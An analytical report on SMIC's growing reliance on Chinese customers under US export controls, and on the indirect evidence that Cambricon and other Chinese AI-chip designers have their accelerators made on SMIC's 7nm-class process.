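# SMIC's shift to Chinese customers and its work for chip designers beyond Huawei

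## How SMIC's revenue moved from foreign to Chinese customers

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, or contract chipmaker. It manufactures chips that other companies design. Its typical customer is a fabless designer, which develops and sells chips but owns no factory. SMIC also takes orders from integrated device manufacturers, which have their own factories but outsource some production. SMIC reported revenue of $9.33 billion in its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) and ranked itself second in the world among pure-play foundries, which sell no chips of their own.

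A foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a design. Foundries also measure capacity in wafers. SMIC reports its wafer counts in 8-inch equivalents, so one 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Customers usually pay by the wafer, so a low yield makes each working chip more expensive.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. Most of the chips SMIC describes in its filings are made on mature nodes, usually 28nm and above. These are power-management chips, display drivers, flash memory, radio chips, image sensors and ordinary logic. SMIC also has advanced capacity, which here means production lines for 7nm-class chips and better. Its 7nm-class process is called N+2.

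Customers in China supplied 57% of SMIC's revenue in 2018 and almost 91% in the third quarter of 2026. The dollar figures do not show foreign customers leaving, although US restrictions gave them reasons to.

### The US restrictions

The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. A listing does not generally forbid others to buy from the listed company, although an American designer may need a licence to send its design files to a listed foundry.

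Ordinary export controls cover goods made in the United States or containing enough American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly every chip factory uses some American tools, the rule can apply to foundries in Taiwan or Shanghai.

Huawei was affected first. In May 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a version of the rule aimed at Huawei, which was already on the Entity List, and tightened it in August. From mid-September any foundry using American tools, including SMIC, needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. According to press reports at the time, SMIC had only recently begun making a 14nm phone processor, the Kirin 710A, for Huawei's design arm HiSilicon. SMIC's revenue fell from $1,083 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $981 million in the fourth, the first full quarter after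 the cut-off. The share of that drop due to Huawei is not public.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List. It said it would presume denial of licences for items needed only for nodes of 10nm and below and judge other applications case by case, so SMIC could still hope to buy equipment for older processes. SMIC notes among its risk factors that some of its affiliates were added to the list in 2024 under "Footnote 5", which also brings certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment under the foreign direct product rule.

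SMIC's revenue rose 39.3% in the first year after the company was added to the Entity List, from $3,907 million to $5,443 million. SMIC (2022) told shareholders that a global chip shortage and strong demand for local manufacturing had given it a rare opportunity, but that the Entity List had created many obstacles.

A later American measure targets SMIC's customers rather than its suppliers. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act passed in December 2022 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. The ban, due to take effect in December 2027, does not forbid private American companies from using SMIC. But a designer whose chips may end up in equipment sold to the US government has a reason to move them to another foundry before then, which takes considerable time and money.

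### Revenue by region

SMIC divides its revenue among China, America and Eurasia. In the percentages below, the Chinese share for 2018 comes from SMIC (2019), the figures for 2024 and 2025 from the 2025 annual report, and those for the second quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 from SMIC (2026). TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed the split for the third quarter of 2025. The figures for the third quarter of 2026, which SMIC released on 12 November 2026, come from 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The last two columns are approximate because they show each share multiplied by total revenue.

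| Period | Revenue ($m) | China | America | Eurasia | China ($m) | Elsewhere ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,360 | 57.0% | 43.0% with Eurasia | | 1,915 | 1,445 |
| 2024 | 8,030 | 84.6% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 6,793 | 1,237 |
| 2025 | 9,327 | 85.6% | 11.6% | 2.8% | 7,984 | 1,343 |
| 2Q25 | 2,209 | 84.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 1,858 | 351 |
| 3Q25 | 2,382 | 86.2% | 10.8% | 3.0% | 2,053 | 329 |
| 1Q26 | 2,505 | 88.9% | 9.3% | 1.8% | 2,227 | 278 |
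| 2Q26 | 3,006 | 90.2% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 2,711 | 295 |
| 3Q26 | 3,190 | 90.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 2,897 | 293 |

The second-quarter 2026 release does not define the three regions. In a footnote to releases from around 2019 and 2020, SMIC counted companies headquartered in the United States as American, even when their products shipped to customers elsewhere. If SMIC still sorts customers this way, a chip it makes in Shanghai for an American designer counts as American revenue, even if the chip goes into a phone assembled in Shenzhen. The 2018 results referred to "China-region" customers and the current ones refer to "China", so comparisons between them may hide a change in which customers are included.

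Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, SMIC's quarterly revenue rose from $2,209 million to $3,006 million. China's share rose from 84.1% to about 90.2%, mostly because Chinese revenue grew, from about $1,858 million to $2,711 million, a gain of $853 million. American revenue fell from about $285 million to $246 million and Eurasian revenue from about $66 million to $48 million, a combined drop of some $57 million. If foreign revenue had stayed the same, China's share would still have risen to about 88.5%, which accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 percentage points of the increase.

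The pattern is stronger over a longer period. SMIC's revenue from customers outside China was about $1,445 million in 2018 and $1,343 million in 2025, while its Chinese revenue roughly quadrupled and its total revenue almost tripled. The company's total 2018 revenue included $164 million of technology licensing. Without it, the foreign figure for that year is nearer $1,374 million, which makes the decline even smaller.

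The same holds if the count starts in 2020, the year SMIC was added to the Entity List. Chinese customers alone paid SMIC $7,984 million in 2025, more than twice its total revenue in 2020. If China's share in 2020 was no higher than in 2018, an assumption that favors the theory that foreign customers left, foreign revenue would have fallen by about $340 million by 2025, while Chinese revenue rose by more than $5.7 billion. American revenue sometimes grew even as its share fell. In 2025, for example, it rose to $1,082 million from about $996 million the year before, while its share fell from 12.4% to 11.6%.

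The restrictions may still have affected SMIC's foreign customers. A foundry that nearly triples its sales would normally expect to sell more abroad, but SMIC's foreign sales hardly grew. Its American revenue also fell 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which would fit with chip designers preparing for Section 5949, although SMIC publishes nothing that connects the two.

### Clients on the record

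SMIC does not name its largest customers, so most of the documented names come from the customers or from old joint announcements. The clearest foreign example is Qualcomm, the American phone chip designer. In 2015 the two companies announced that SMIC was manufacturing Qualcomm's Snapdragon 410 processor at 28nm. Press accounts often add Broadcom and Texas Instruments, but an old business relationship is weak evidence that a company still orders wafers from SMIC.

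GigaDevice, a Beijing designer of flash memory and microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances and machinery, has named SMIC as a wafer supplier in its filings. Chips like these are typical of SMIC's ordinary business.

### Overseas orders and Chinese demand in 2026

In May 2026 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that overseas clients were moving orders to China because capacity elsewhere was short. In August the company also wrote in its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) that "overseas orders have returned". But in November Zhao emphasized Chinese customers. Their demand was growing faster than the company's overall demand, and SMIC had shifted capacity to meet it, according to 东方财富网's report from the third-quarter results call, *中芯国际赵海军：中国客户需求增速高于公司整体需求增速* (2026).

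The two remarks are compatible, because one concerns an amount and the other a rate of growth. American revenue rose from about $233 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $246 million in the second and $249 million in the third. This growth of about 7% in half a year is consistent with a modest return of foreign orders. Chinese revenue rose by 30% over the same two quarters, so America's share fell even though its revenue rose. The largest Chinese increase came in the second quarter, when revenue from China grew 22%, the most of any region, as Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reported. American revenue was about 14% lower than a year earlier in the second quarter, but only about 3% lower in the third.

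Still, the return is small. Revenue from outside China was only about $15 million higher in the third quarter than in the first, while revenue from China rose by about $670 million. Some of the orders Zhao described in May may not have become revenue yet, since wafers take months to make. The August wording is also ambiguous. In the same document, SMIC wrote of foundry demand returning to mainland China as supply chains localised, and some of that may be Chinese designers moving work home from foundries abroad, which SMIC would book as Chinese revenue.

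SMIC had almost no spare capacity. According to 凤凰网财经, it used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7% in the second, while monthly capacity grew by less than 2%, to about 1.12 million wafers. With its lines that full, SMIC could serve some customers faster only by serving others more slowly, so the rising Chinese share of revenue partly reflects which customers it chose to supply. A Chinese rule on where a chip counts as having been made gives foreign designers a reason to manufacture in China, but in 2026 they were competing for wafers with a much larger group of local buyers.

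### Which products grew

SMIC also reports the percentage of its wafer revenue that comes from chips for each type of device. The table converts these percentages to dollars, rounded to the nearest $10 million. The third-quarter column uses the shipments and average price reported by 凤凰网财经.

| Application | 2Q25 ($m) | 2Q26 ($m) | 3Q26 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 530 | 480 | 440 |
| Computers and tablets | 310 | 440 | 560 |
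| Consumer electronics | 860 | 1,260 | 1,240 |
| Connectivity and internet of things | 170 | 190 | 230 |
| Industrial and automotive | 220 | 470 | 590 |

SMIC's wafer revenue grew by about $750 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Consumer electronics accounted for $400 million of the increase, and industrial and automotive chips for $250 million. Revenue from smartphone chips, once a quarter of the total, fell.

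SMIC has no category for data centres and does not disclose where it would record an AI accelerator, a processor built to train or run AI models. The obvious place would be computers and tablets. Even if accelerators accounted for all of that category's growth, which is unlikely, they would explain only $130 million of the $750 million. The category gained another $120 million in the third quarter, as much as industrial and automotive, so its weight is increasing. This estimate depends on a guess about classification, however. SMIC could also record accelerators under consumer electronics, a broad category whose contents outsiders cannot check.

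Zhao said the markets for computers, industrial and automotive products, and connected devices had not changed much in the third quarter, yet SMIC's revenue from them rose by 26%, 26% and 18% on the previous quarter. SMIC was therefore taking a larger share of these markets. IT之家's report on the call, *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱，本土化切换带动三领域增长* (2026), says Zhao credited localisation, the replacement of foreign chips or foreign manufacturing with Chinese alternatives, along with manufacturing processes that SMIC had prepared in advance.

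When orders for phone chips and some consumer chips weakened, SMIC moved the freed capacity to specialty memory and BCD chips. The BCD process puts three kinds of transistor on one chip so that the chip can handle both control signals and substantial electrical power. BCD chips manage power in phones, cars and servers, and IT之家 lists battery monitoring and smart power switches among SMIC's automotive BCD products.

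AI has also added to demand for SMIC's chips, though indirectly. According to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the state-owned *Global Times*, Zhao named BCD, specialty memory and controller chips as the "AI-related" products for which demand beat the company's expectations. Servers with AI accelerators also need chips to regulate power, store start-up code and manage drives and fans. Many of them can be made on mature nodes, so foundries can earn a good deal from the AI boom without making accelerators. In its interim report, SMIC also describes robust demand for "AI peripheral chips".

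In the first half of 2026, SMIC shipped 14.9% more wafers than a year earlier, and its average price rose about 7%, from $903 to $966 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer. Volume therefore contributed roughly twice as much to revenue growth as price. SMIC attributed the higher average price partly to increases it had negotiated for products in short supply, and partly to a change in product mix, which could include more advanced wafers. It also said some customers were building up stock in case supplies ran short, so part of the 2026 growth may come from orders that would otherwise have been placed in later quarters.

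All seven research projects listed in the interim report are on mature nodes, from 28nm to 180nm. The list is limited evidence of what SMIC is researching, because a company under export controls has strong reason to leave out its advanced work.

### What SMIC does not disclose

SMIC's releases used to split wafer revenue by node but now split it only by wafer size. In the third quarter of 2026, 12-inch wafers made up 78.9% of wafer revenue, but SMIC's 12-inch lines make 28nm and older chips as well as 7nm-class ones. No one can therefore calculate the company's advanced-node revenue from its published accounts, and estimates of it come from analysts.

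SMIC reports only how concentrated its sales are among customers. Its largest customer accounted for 8.0% of 2025 revenue, or about $746 million. The five largest together accounted for 35.8%, which works out to an average of about $650 million for each of the other four. If SMIC's count is complete, no customer, including Huawei, paid it more than about $746 million directly in 2025. However, a buyer could have spent more by ordering through intermediaries or through several companies that SMIC may count separately. The accounts also don't show whether Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI accelerators, is among the five.

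SMIC's revenue figures may also leave out some activity. SMIC invested $958 million in associates in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to 凤凰网财经, another $1,306 million in the third. It did not name the recipients of the later sum. An associate is a company in which SMIC holds a significant stake but not control, so SMIC records a share of its profit or loss but none of its sales. Some of these associates are investment funds. If any of them operates a chip factory, the wafers it sells to its own customers do not appear in SMIC's revenue breakdowns by region or application.

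## What is known of Cambricon's chips made at SMIC

Cambricon Technologies is a fabless designer of AI accelerators in Beijing. The brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi founded it in 2016, and it earned its first annual profit in 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). Its revenue that year was 6.5 billion yuan, more than five times its 2024 revenue. Journalists and analysts say Cambricon uses SMIC's N+2 process, but neither company has confirmed this. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, analysts' estimates and indirect signs in Cambricon's accounts.

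### The move from TSMC to SMIC

Cambricon sells its data-centre chips under the name Siyuan. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made the Siyuan 290 of 2021 on its 7nm process, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). The annual report of Cambricon (寒武纪 in Chinese), *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists the 290 among the chips the company designed for 7nm and other advanced processes, but does not name the foundry.

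The US Commerce Department added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022. Cambricon told investors in an April 2025 notice that the listing had restricted its purchases of American products and technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC could no longer supply Cambricon's advanced chips without a licence. Cambricon still names the listing as a risk to its supply chain and warns that changing suppliers costs money.

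TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes the next chip, the Siyuan 590, on N+2, and dates its volume production to the third quarter of 2024. Because the 290 was already a 7nm chip, switching foundries did not make the circuits denser. TrendForce estimates the 590's performance gain at only 15–20%, due to better memory and more computing units. The Siyuan 690 was still in testing in December 2025, and TrendForce thought mass production might slip to the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources also expected Cambricon to rely on N+2 in 2026.

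Neither account cites a teardown, in which engineers open a chip and identify the process from its circuits. Cambricon's product lists end with the 290 and 370, omitting both newer chips. SMIC is still the likely manufacturer because TrendForce considers SMIC's N+2 the most advanced process in China with a stable yield.

Cambricon's accounts fit the date TrendForce gives. In a note for the broker Huatai Securities, 谢 (2024) recorded that Cambricon's prepayments to suppliers rose by 304 million yuan in the third quarter of 2024, to 854 million, and its inventory by 780 million, to 1,015 million. Sales jumped in the next quarter. Growth rates in Wallstreetcn's *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double* (2025) imply revenue of about 185 million yuan for the first nine months of 2024, which leaves about 989 million for the fourth quarter. A large contract at the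 end of the year could also explain the jump in sales, but it would explain the earlier rise in inventory less well.

### What Cambricon discloses about its suppliers

In 2025, Cambricon bought 4.20 billion yuan (about $580 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar) of goods and services from its largest supplier, which it did not name. That was 55% of its purchases. The supplier could be SMIC. Judging by SMIC's accounts, a customer paying that much could be among its five largest. But the supplier could equally be a memory vendor, or a trading company that buys from several manufacturers.

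Cambricon's prepayments to suppliers are also suggestive. At the end of 2025 they totaled 745 million yuan, 94% of it to one company. A foundry with full lines can ask customers to pay ahead for capacity, but Cambricon does not disclose what the money was for. The total had fallen slightly from 774 million yuan a year earlier, so it is not evidence that Cambricon was reserving more capacity.

Cambricon says it left some information out of its annual report because publishing it could harm the company or related parties. It does not say what it withheld, but the name of a Chinese foundry making chips for a company on the Entity List would be an obvious candidate.

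### Estimates of output

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including as many as 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. Tom's Hardware compared the 500,000 target with 142,000 for 2025, which it attributed to Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's analysts expected far fewer chips in 2025, according to 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, which took their estimates from a social media post. *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) gives an estimate of 116,000 for 2025. Cambricon published its own total in March 2026.

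| Origin of figure | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon, in its annual report | 127,673 made; 117,436 sold | | Chips and boards, all models |
| Estimate given by Peddie | 116,000 | | Accelerators shipped |
| Goldman Sachs, via Tom's Hardware | 142,000 | | AI chips made |
| Bloomberg's sources, via Tom's Hardware | | 500,000 | All accelerators, including up to 300,000 590s and 690s |
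| JPMorgan, via 3dtested | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 | Large chips from SMIC, at the wafer stage |

The 2026 estimates differ partly because JPMorgan counted only large chips from SMIC. The low end of its range matches the 300,000 that Bloomberg's sources gave for the 590 and 690. The larger discrepancy is in 2025, when Cambricon made more than four times as many units as JPMorgan expected it to get from SMIC.

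Some of those units were probably smaller or older products, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Cambricon's data-centre products brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025. Even if it sold 30,000 large chips at 100,000 yuan each, the other 87,000 or so units would have to average about 40,000 yuan to make up the rest. That is a high price for smaller or older products, although sales of complete servers would lower the figure somewhat.

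Timing probably matters more. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, and that packaging and assembly take another two. Many of the accelerators Cambricon completed in 2025 would therefore have started as wafers in 2024. Cambricon began 2025 with 1.77 billion yuan of inventory, equal to 61% of the cost of everything it sold that year. If that inventory supplied 61% of the units Cambricon made, about 50,000 units would still have come from later deliveries. So JPMorgan's estimate for 2025 was probably too low, unless another foundry made some of the chips.

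Cambricon could also have been using up chips that TSMC made before the 2022 listing. Its inventory was valued at only about 235 million yuan in mid-2024, so it probably had no large stock of them unless it had already written down their value or another company was holding them.

Cambricon rejected the reports of its 2026 plans on the day they appeared, 4 December 2025. In a "serious statement", it called that day's media and online information about its products, customers, supply and capacity forecasts false and misleading, Wallstreetcn reported. It did not say which figures were wrong or provide others. Cambricon had also denied rumours of new products that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Chip Firm Cambricon Dives 9% After Warning of Risks* (2025). In February 2026 it denied having issued weak revenue guidance, according to Zheng's *Cambricon Denies Rumor of Below-Expected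 Revenue Guidance After AI Chipmaker's Shares Tumble* (2026). The December statement is a reason to treat the 500,000 target as unconfirmed, but it is too broad to show that SMIC isn't the manufacturer.

### How yield changes the number of wafers

A die is the piece of a wafer that becomes a chip, or part of one. The example below assumes a die of 700 square millimetres, the size JPMorgan uses as its unit for counting Huawei's accelerators. The 590's die may be a different size.

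A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second is an estimate of the number of incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 700 mm² die, this gives 101 − 25, or about 76 dies. The table shows how many wafers Cambricon would need for 300,000 working chips.

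| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers a year, one die per chip | Wafers a year, two dies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 20,000 (about 1,650 a month) | 40,000 (about 3,300 a month) |
| 40% | 30 | 10,000 (about 820 a month) | 20,000 (about 1,650 a month) |

Doubling the yield halves the wafers needed, so it raises output as much as doubling Cambricon's share of SMIC's lines would. The highest figure in the table, 3,300 wafers, is about 7,400 in the 8-inch equivalents SMIC uses, or 0.7% of its monthly capacity. But only a small part of that capacity can make 7nm-class chips, and Cambricon competes with Huawei for it.

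The 20% yield is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes Bloomberg's figure as applying to Cambricon's largest dies. TrendForce gives a similar yield for N+3 and N+4, SMIC's more advanced processes, and says N+2 has the best yield in China. Peddie repeated the 20% figure in November 2026 without citing a new measurement.

Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A 20% yield on a 700 mm² die implies about 0.23 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, the 107 mm² processor that SMIC makes for Huawei's phones would have a yield of about 78%. SMIC could therefore get good yields on phone chips made with N+2 and still lose most of Cambricon's dies. Cambricon may be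 able to switch off the damaged parts of some faulty dies and sell them as slower products.

Cambricon's profits do not rule out such a low yield. It spent about 12,500 yuan on direct materials for each unit it sold in 2025. If all of that went on wafers with 15 working dies each, Cambricon could have paid up to about 190,000 yuan ($26,000) per wafer. That is about twelve times SMIC's average price for the same area of silicon, so Cambricon could have paid a high price per wafer even if it spent much of the money on memory.

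### Results in 2026

Cambricon's quarterly revenue figures come from its annual report, a June 2026 risk notice and Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total minus the first and third quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue (bn yuan) | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
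| 1Q25 | 1.11 | | |
| 2Q25 | 1.77 | +59% | |
| 3Q25 | 1.73 | −2% | |
| 4Q25 | 1.89 | +9% | |
| 1Q26 | 2.88 | +53% | +160% |
| 2Q26 | 3.11 | +8% | +76% |
| 3Q26 | 3.53 | +14% | +104% |

Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, linked the second-quarter slowdown to supply constraints and growing domestic competition, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026). Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*, also called supply capacity the key issue. Year-on-year growth recovered in the third quarter, partly because revenue had dipped in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue has tended to jump and then level off, which could happen if SMIC released capacity in blocks or if a few large customers placed orders in rounds.

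Demand for Cambricon's chips appears strong. Peddie cites a Caixin report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance, more than all the chips and boards Cambricon sold in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance accounts for over half of Cambricon's orders. But Cambricon's largest customer accounted for only 26% of its 2025 revenue, so if ByteDance's share of sales was also over half, it must have bought through several server makers.

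If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third, Cambricon's 2026 revenue will be about 13.1 billion yuan. That is close to the 13.9 billion that Donghai Securities, a Chinese broker, forecast in 2025, but well below the 16.9 billion that 张, 林 and 王 (2026), writing for Huatai, forecast in February. To reach the Huatai figure, Cambricon would need fourth-quarter revenue of 7.3 billion yuan, more than twice its quarterly record.

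Forecasts of chip numbers are harder to test because revenue per unit changes so much. Cambricon's revenue from data-centre and edge products averaged about 30,000 yuan per chip or board in 2024 and 55,000 in 2025. The average depends on the mix of models, memory costs and sales of complete servers, and a board can carry more than one chip. At the 2025 average, revenue of 13.1 billion yuan would mean sales of about 240,000 units. To sell 500,000 on that revenue, Cambricon would have to average only 26,000 yuan each, less than half the 2025 level. Its gross margin stayed near 55% in the first half, which makes so large a drop in price unlikely. Cambricon will therefore probably miss the reported target, but JPMorgan's lower estimate could still prove right because many wafers started in 2026 will not become sales until 2027.

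Cambricon's inventory has grown much faster than its sales, from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.66 billion at the end of September 2026. At a 55% margin, the September stock is enough to cover about seven quarters of sales at the third-quarter rate. If it is mostly processor dies, SMIC has already delivered much of what Cambricon needs for its next increase in sales, and memory or packaging may be the bottleneck. If it is mostly memory, Cambricon may be waiting for SMIC to deliver dies.

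The last detailed breakdown, from December 2025, does not settle the matter. Raw materials had risen from 0.35 billion to 2.97 billion yuan over the year, while goods at outside processors rose only from 1.39 billion to 1.49 billion. Cambricon does not separate wafers from memory within raw materials, and it says it built up stock in response to rising prices. It will need far more wafers and memory to meet its target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue from 2026 to 2028. After 13.1 billion in 2026, it would have to average more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028.

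## The other Chinese designers competing for SMIC's advanced capacity

The first 7nm-class chip known to have come from SMIC was a bitcoin-mining processor, not a chip for Huawei or Cambricon. MinerVa sold it in its mining machines, and TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, bought one on the open market. TechInsights announced the result in 2022 in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. Its follow-up study, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, reported similarities with TSMC's 7nm process.

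MinerVa dated the start of production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. That was about two years before Huawei sold its first phone with an N+2 processor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, originally labelled MinerVa's process N+2. Its teardown team now calls it N+1, an earlier version, in a report by STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*

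The mining chip measured only 19.3 mm², so SMIC could make it on an immature process. At 0.23 defects per square centimetre, the rate in the Cambricon example, about 96% of such dies would work. At ten times that rate, 64% would still work, but almost no 700 mm² accelerator dies would. The chip is good evidence that SMIC took 7nm-class orders from outside Huawei early on, but it doesn't show that SMIC could already make AI accelerators.

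### Why AI designers turned to SMIC

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, added the chip designers Biren, of Shanghai, and Moore Threads, of Beijing, to the Entity List, along with several of their subsidiaries. The bureau's *Entity List Additions* (2023) sets a presumption of denial for licences and applies "footnote 4", which invokes the foreign direct product rule. Both companies, like Cambricon, therefore needed a licence to use TSMC.

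Designers outside the list could still use TSMC if their chips stayed below US performance limits. Reuters reported in 2024 that one of them, MetaX, had sent TSMC a less powerful design to meet those limits. That option narrowed in November 2024, when TSMC told Chinese customers it would stop making AI chips for them at 7nm and below, according to the Financial Times. Shortly before, TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's accelerators. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million such dies in violation of export controls.

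The US Bureau of Industry and Security then issued the "foundry rule", *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Foundries had previously relied on designers' descriptions and on a warning sign, the combination of more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. The bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

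Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip at 16nm or below needs a licence, whoever the customer is. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved the designer or if the designer meets certain criteria, which companies based in China do not. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Many phone processors are under this limit but large AI accelerators generally are not, which helps explain why Xiaomi could keep using TSMC for phone chips while AI designers had to look elsewhere.

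The Bureau of Industry and Security later corrected the foundry rule's licence requirement. In May 2025 it announced the withdrawal of a separate rule on worldwide AI chip exports, but not of the foundry rule. It is unclear whether the foundry rule still applied unchanged in late 2026. Repealing it would do little for Biren or Moore Threads while they remain on the Entity List, so it would mainly help designers not on the list, such as MetaX.

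### The designers and the evidence for SMIC

Companies listing in Shanghai can ask to withhold suppliers' names as commercial secrets, and Hong Kong prospectuses often replace the names with letters. As with Cambricon, the evidence that SMIC makes these designers' chips is therefore mostly indirect. TrendForce lists Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head and Baidu's chip affiliate Kunlunxin among the companies that rely on SMIC's N+2 process for their high-end products.

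Two press reports support parts of that list. Nikkei Asia's sources named several of the designers as recipients of Chinese advanced capacity, in an article republished by KrASIA (*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*). The Financial Times named MetaX and Biren as smaller customers that would gain from an expansion at SMIC, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025).

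| Designer | AI product | Earlier foundry | Evidence for SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu series | TSMC | Fairly strong: TrendForce, Nikkei's sources, reported "domestic 7nm" process |
| Moore Threads | MTT series | TSMC | Moderate: TrendForce, Nikkei's sources |
| MetaX | C600 | TSMC | Moderate: TrendForce, Nikkei's and the Financial Times' sources |
| Biren | BR series | TSMC | Moderate: TrendForce, the Financial Times' sources |
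| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | P800 | Samsung | Mixed: TrendForce, but Samsung packaged some units |
| Hygon, with Sugon | DCU | Not clear | Weak: Nikkei's sources name only Sugon |

T-Head has the best-supported link to SMIC. In *Alibaba’s T-Head PPU*, Peddie describes an accelerator with 96 gigabytes of HBM and a "domestic 7nm process". In March 2026, Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips, in a story Dawn published as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. If Peddie is right about the process, SMIC almost certainly makes the chip.

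T-Head is also a large customer if its shipment figures are accurate. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's new processor shows applications are key to AI chip success* (2026) cites domestic reports that total Zhenwu shipments had reached several hundred thousand and passed Cambricon's. Alibaba unveiled a successor, the M890, in May. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* gives shipments of 560,000 units, which probably include earlier Zhenwu chips, since the M890 was new.

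Making 560,000 single-die chips would take roughly 19,000 to 37,000 wafers at 15 to 30 working dies per wafer, the range in the Cambricon example. Yet Nikkei's sources rank T-Head behind Cambricon for capacity. T-Head may use smaller dies, which give more chips per wafer, or a foreign foundry may have made some of its early units.

A TechInsights teardown, *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process*, identifies TSMC's 7nm process in a Moore Threads graphics card launched in late 2022. The 2023 listing then forced the company to find another manufacturer. In July 2026, Moore Threads and Hygon both forecast surging sales, according to *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026). The forecasts suggest that both companies have a source of chips, but do not identify it.

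Hygon's data-centre accelerator, which it calls a DCU, competes with Nvidia's older A100. According to KrASIA, Hygon's AI chip revenue reached 2.74 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up 45%. Hygon also designs server processors, so it may need advanced wafers for both. Nikkei's sources list Sugon rather than Hygon among the companies waiting for capacity. Sugon mainly builds computers and is a major shareholder in Hygon, so Sugon's allocation could be for Hygon's chips, but this is an inference.

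Dawn reports that Biren lost access to TSMC soon after it was added to the US Entity List. MetaX was not on the list but faced the same cut-off for AI chips in 2024, and it has promoted its C600 as the product of a domestic supply chain. That claim is consistent with SMIC making the chip at 7nm, though a supply chain also includes packaging and memory.

Kunlunxin's use of SMIC is the hardest to establish. Shilov's *Samsung Kicks Off Mass Production of AI Chip for Baidu* (2019) reported that Samsung had agreed to make Kunlunxin's first chip at 14nm. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) found two versions of the current P800, one in a Samsung package and the other in a Chinese one. The packages are interchangeable in a system. Packaging is separate from making the die, so a Chinese package does not show that SMIC made the die inside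 it. Kunlunxin may be moving orders from Samsung to SMIC, but the evidence does not show how far any move has gone.

### Who decides which designers get wafers

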